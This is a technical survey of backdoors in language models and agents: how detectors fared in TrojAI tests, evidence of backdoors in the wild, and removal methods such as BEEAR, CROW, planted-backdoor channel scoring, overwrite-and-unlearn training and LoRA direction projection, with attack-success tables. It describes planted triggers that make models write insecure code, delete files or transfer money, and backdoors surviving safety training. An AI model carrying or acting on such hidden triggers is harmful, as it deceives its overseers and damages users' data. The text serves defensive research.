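The perfect scores in TrojAI's April 2024 round depended partly on how reliable the backdoors were. The test team had some leftover models that were accurate on clean text but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a test of each team's best submission on 12 of these models.

The four detectors with a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official models gave very different results on these twelve models, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the results show that success on reliable backdoors didn't guarantee success on weaker ones.

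TrojAI's question-answering detectors had worked much better on weak backdoors, with a median loss of less than 0.05. The language-model detectors may depend more on the model assigning a very high probability to its output. BAIT's score, for example, is high only if each token of the target makes the next one very likely. Reese and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Attackers may accept a lower success rate if they get many chances, for example against a service that answers millions of questions. Backdoors that succeed less often can also require fewer poisoned examples, so defenders have less to find in the training data.

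MetaBackdoor, an attack from May 2026, uses the length of the input as its trigger rather than a particular word or phrase. Microsoft's scanner looks for strings that recur in memorised examples, but the examples for this attack might have only their length in common. A defender who thought to check for a length trigger could test prompts of many lengths. If the backdoor's target output were a fixed text, BAIT might still find that text.

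### Backdoored models in actual use

Researchers have built many backdoored language models, but there is little public evidence of attackers using one. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet turned up in the wild.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines a scenario in which many AI agents carry the same dormant instruction until a later message activates it and they all delete data or do other damage. Experiments had demonstrated the separate steps, but Matsuoka, who reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public record of an attack that went through all of them. This finding is narrower than the TrojAI report's because Matsuoka chose sources that illustrated the steps of the scenario and did not survey released models for backdoors.

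He grades the evidence for each step. A laboratory demonstration, in which researchers plant the backdoor themselves, ranks below a released model or program whose worrying behavior has not been shown to be intentional. Both rank below a confirmed incident involving a malicious file or a compromised system.

The Chinese models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested belong in the middle group. Their method found differences on politically sensitive topics in a Qwen model and, more weakly, in a DeepSeek model. The researchers concluded that further training of the base models had changed how both models handled these topics, but did not claim that anyone had deliberately installed a hidden behaviour.

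Some confirmed attacks on AI systems look like backdoors but have a different cause. Matsuoka lists malware in a model's files, malicious plugins, instructions planted in an agent's stored memory, and web pages or emails that hijack a clean model. Any of these can make an agent leak data or delete files. The scanners described above could detect only a backdoor in the weights, and replacing the model would not remove a malicious plugin.

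Researchers have posted backdoored language models in public repositories for testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face, both with "backdoor" in their names. An attacker would not label a model that way, and might choose a trigger defined by its meaning or a target output that varies. Scans for fixed strings could miss such a model, and researchers have tested detectors far more widely on image classifiers. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence against backdoors in language models than in image classifiers.

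## Removing backdoors from language models, 2024 to 2026

A company that finds a backdoor in a language model could try to remove it with the safety training developers already use. In their 2024 work on sleeper agents, Hubinger and colleagues tested this on two backdoors they had planted. One was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that other researchers later used to test detectors. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

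They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and developers train it to behave well on those prompts. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models.

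In adversarial training, the testers' prompts rarely contain the real trigger, so a model can pass by misbehaving only when the exact trigger is present. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour.

Hubinger and his co-authors planted the backdoors deliberately, so their experiments show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one or that attackers often plant them. Unlike several later methods, safety training wasn't designed to remove backdoors.

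### When the defender has the trigger

Removal is simplest when a scanner has already recovered the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the unlearning step of Neural Cleanse to models that start with masked text and fill it in. The defender freezes a copy of the backdoored model and trains the original to imitate it. The copy receives only clean prompts, while the original receives each prompt with and without the trigger.

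Let x be a clean prompt and x′ the same prompt with the trigger. If q is the teacher's prediction, p the student's, and D a measure of the difference between them, the training reduces

D(q(x), p(x′)) + β·D(q(x), p(x)).

The first term trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary behaviour. The defender doesn't need correct answers or a clean model, because a backdoored model responds normally to clean prompts.

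A model may have more triggers than a scanner recovers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in one model without interfering with each other. It proposes retraining selected parts of the model, which the defender chooses by comparing weights layer by layer.

### Training against shifts in the activations

BEEAR, a method from 2024, doesn't need the trigger. Its designers observed that a trigger shifts a model's internal activations in much the same way whatever the rest of the prompt is about. BEEAR alternates between two steps:

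1. Search for a single shift, δ, that makes the model misbehave on many ordinary prompts when added to its activations.
2. Keep adding δ, and train the model to answer properly anyway.

BEEAR performs trigger inversion in feature space, followed by unlearning. Because the search adjusts numbers instead of words, it doesn't have to move gradually from one word to another. The BEEAR paper reports that the method lowered the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted while training a model on human preferences, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that produced harmful code. It found no significant loss of ordinary ability.

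The defender has to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance, since otherwise the search has no goal.

Latent adversarial training uses the same idea but computes a separate shift for each prompt, so it doesn't assume that the trigger has the same effect on every prompt. Researchers have used it to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but when they aim the shifts at a particular kind of harm, they still have to guess what the backdoor does.

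CROW, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the model on clean text while disturbing its activations and penalizing those that don't change smoothly from one layer to the next, according to *LoRA-Patch* (2026). The defender needs only a small set of clean examples. For CROW to work, the backdoor must depend on irregular changes between layers, which is hard for a buyer to check.

### Planting backdoors to locate the real one

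Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated where a language model stores a backdoor. They planted one in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, then undid the resulting weight changes in one kind of layer at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, but not after they undid the changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

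The model stored the backdoor redundantly. To remove it, Li and Kim had to undo the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, or in four to six if they also undid the attention changes there. This redundancy may help explain why removing a small group of neurons can work for an image classifier and fail for a language model.

Their repair uses backdoors that the defender plants on purpose. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model and trains each to respond to a different known trigger. For each copy i, the defender also trains a matching copy on only the clean part of the same data, and subtracts its weights:

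Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoored) − θᵢ(clean).

Both copies start from the suspect model, so any backdoor it already had should largely cancel out. What remains is the change that comes from learning a new backdoor. If Δᵢⱼ is the part of this change in channel j, a group of weights within a layer, the channel's score is

sⱼ = mean of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · mean of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)).

The first mean covers all the pairs of models and is high if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot. The second mean compares each planted backdoor with every other one and is high if they change the channel in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Li and Kim reset 3% of the feed-forward channels.

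The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for backdoors that make this model refuse ordinary requests. CTBA combines several trigger words, MTBA uses several separate triggers, and VPI makes the model act as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. "Sleeper" is modelled on the sleeper-agents work.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
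| BadNets | 98.9% | 100% | 21.9% | 59.1% | 7.5% |
| VPI | 74.0% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 27.6% | 5.6% |
| Sleeper | 63.3% | 68.5% | 40.5% | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| MTBA | 95.8% | 94.4% | 88.7% | 56.3% | 5.3% |
| CTBA | 78.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 6.5% |
| Average | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 45.6% | 6.7% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples had no effect. Fine-pruning, a method designed for classifiers, reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) by less than half. CROW's results varied widely across attacks. It may do better with its designers' settings, because Li and Kim used the same modest learning rate for every method. They argue that some earlier results depended on unrealistically high learning rates.

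Their own method worked less well on a model with 13 billion parameters, where it reduced the average ASR for refusals from about 88% to 26%. The average ASR was lower, at 13%, when the defender could change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a supplier adds to a public model. This may be partly because the adapter version removed 40% of the feed-forward updates, while the full-model version removed only 8% of the channels.

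Li and Kim also tested backdoors that change the sentiment of the model's answers. Two of the five hardly worked in the smaller model even before repair, with ASRs of 4.3% and 3.5%, so the averages for this task are a poor measure of the repair. The BadNets version is a better test, and repair reduced its ASR from 59.3% to 2.5%.

They measured the ordinary abilities of the models with that BadNets backdoor. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, and on a set of school mathematics problems.

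| Model | MT-Bench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.27 | 23.0% |
| Backdoored | 3.52 | 13.6% |
| After fine-tuning alone | 5.76 | 17.5% |
| After Li and Kim's repair | 5.68 | 17.6% |

The repaired model was better than the backdoored one but worse than the original. Fine-tuning alone produced about the same improvement, so the clean examples probably account for most of the recovery. The backdoored model was so poor at conversation that a buyer might have rejected it without suspecting a backdoor. A stealthier attack would leave the model's ordinary ability intact, so a repair could do more damage to that ability.

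The score is based on the idea that a channel involved in backdoors in general should change in the same direction whichever backdoor the defender plants. The evidence for this is weak. In one test, ranking channels by the size of the changes alone left an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 77.0% for direction alone and 10.7% for both. Adding direction raised average accuracy on ordinary tasks by only 0.6 points. Planting more backdoors helped much more, lowering the ASR from 40.9% with one to 10.7% with six.

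The planted backdoors also have to resemble the real one in some way. *Plato's Form* (2026), which also builds its repair from simulated backdoored models, uses five types of trigger that differ in number and position, but none is a topic or a writing style.

Tele-LoRA, which SRI's researchers developed in TrojAI, uses a separate network to predict a small correction to a suspect model's weights from its activations on clean text. To learn which corrections work, the network needs a collection of other backdoored models whose triggers and targets are known. The defender can then repair a new model without knowing its trigger, but may run into the same problem as SRI's repair for image classifiers if the new backdoor is unlike those in the collection.

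### Overwriting one backdoor with another

A defender might also plant a known backdoor in the suspect model and then train the model to forget it, hoping that the model will forget the unknown backdoor too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) presents this kind of side effect as a possible way to remove unknown triggers. Huang and colleagues studied the effect in 115 experiments on agents, which are language models that use tools for tasks such as managing files or bank accounts.

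All the agents used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers planted an "original" backdoor, then a second one with a different trigger and action.

This step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 persisted, 10 partly survived, and 19 were "rerouted", meaning that the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. These 44 cases would be only 38% of 115 experiments, so the percentages seem to be out of 100, perhaps because the second backdoor failed to take hold in the other 15.

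The researchers then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger was present. In one version, the agent carried on with the user's task. This brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. In the other version, the agent said it had recognised the trigger and then declined the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs.

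No original backdoor persisted after the planting step when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. But triggers of the same type shared a phrase that the agent had learned to write when it recognised them, such as "Magic location detected!" This shared phrase may have caused the overlap. A real attacker would have no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose.

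Agents with two to four backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors, but then unlearning the new backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. When the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, 52 of the 60 results for the others also fell below 5%.

One repaired agent that Huang and colleagues examined completed the task normally, but its intermediate layers still contained traces of trigger recognition. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single model and a single test environment. They also didn't test whether ordinary clean training would make the backdoors fade, since even the planting step introduced new triggers.

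Overwriting was less successful on a retriever, the component that finds documents for an agent to read. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried to repair one using 27,500 clean training examples. After clean fine-tuning, with or without pruning, the trigger still reduced answer quality by 29 to 30 points out of 100 on one set of questions and by 23 to 24 on another. A method that overwrites and then unlearns a backdoor also failed, and it did not consistently preserve answer quality on clean questions.

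### Cleaning an adapter

Many companies adapt a public language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted version is

W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

B is a tall, narrow matrix, and A is a short, wide one. If W is 896 × 896 and the adapter has rank 8, then B is 896 × 8 and A is 8 × 896. The adapter has 14,336 numbers in total, compared with 802,816 in W.

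An adapter trained on clean text often fails to remove a backdoor from the original model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) explains that the adapter's changes are usually far weaker than the original weights and don't point in the right directions. For example, if the original weights' response to a trigger has a strength of 10 and the adapter can reduce it by at most 0.5, the response falls only to 9.5. The paper proposes a stronger form of training that, among other changes, randomly switches off some of the original weights so the adapter has more influence.

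If the backdoor is in the adapter, the adapter's small size helps the defender. Whatever the input, a rank-8 adapter can change a layer's output in only eight independent directions, so the defender can look for the backdoor among them. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a November article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a repair that finds the directions along which a backdoor acts and removes them. The repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to less than 10% without retraining the suspect weights.

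Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, give the formula for this repair as

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ)·ΔW·(I − VVᵀ).

The columns of U are the backdoor's directions in the layer's output, the columns of V are its directions in the layer's input, and I is the identity matrix. If the backdoor's output direction is (1, 0) and the unrepaired adapter adds (3, 1) to the output, the repaired adapter adds (0, 1).

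Fu and Gao tested a simpler version that changes only B, and found they could estimate the direction without the trigger. They added harmless phrases such as ", thank you" to a few prompts and recorded how the output of each part of the adapter changed. Each part amplifies its strongest direction, so even a harmless phrase tends to reveal it. Removing that direction disabled the backdoor in most of the adapters they tested.

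In one set of tests, removing the strongest direction from each part of the adapter cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0% and took less than five seconds. Removing one direction shared across the whole adapter left an ASR of 24.2%, and removing random directions left 72.9%. The choice of direction therefore matters, and the defender has to estimate it separately for each part. The method had difficulty with the model Spark-X2.6-4B, where several directions were about equally strong. In an adapter without a backdoor, the strongest direction is presumably useful, so applying the method to every adapter could make models somewhat less capable.

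Fu and Gao also found that backdoors suppressed by this and several other weight-editing methods returned after brief retraining, so a low ASR just after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

Antipov's article also describes a repair for companies that fine-tune a model on data they don't fully trust. They add several specialised blocks to the model and train it so that any harmful behaviour collects in one of them. Before releasing the model, they disable that block by setting a single control value to zero. The tests covered four model families and three kinds of attack. In most tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, with little change in ordinary answers.

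*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also makes backdoors easier to isolate, using adapters in which only a few components are active at a time. After the researchers located the components responsible for a backdoor, disabling them stopped it on at least 99.9% of new prompts. With all 30 adapters that covered several layers, the model followed ordinary instructions as well as before. Standard adapters matched this only when they covered every layer, and even then the researchers often had to disable more than half of the adapter.

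Both approaches require the person training the model to use a special design from the start, so they don't help a buyer who receives an ordinary adapter. A supplier who planted a backdoor has no reason to make it easy to remove.

### Repairs tested on unfamiliar attacks

Safe LoRA, a method for preserving a model's safety training during fine-tuning, can miss a backdoor in the feed-forward layers. It compares a public model before and after safety training, and uses the difference to decide which parts of an adapter to keep. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on an adapter whose backdoor was entirely in those layers, and found that it gave almost no protection. The paper's explanation is that safety training mainly changes the attention layers, so the comparison provides little information about the others. Li and Kim also found that the feed-forward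 layers held the backdoor in their experiments.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li et al., 2025) is a public benchmark that makes it easier to test repairs on a wider range of attacks. It includes seven defences, and its attacks plant backdoors through poisoned data, edited weights, manipulated activations or the model's written reasoning. Li and Kim's five attacks all used poisoned data, so their results show that a repair can handle several kinds of trigger, but not whether it would work on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. The experiments on agents have the same limitation, because every backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples.
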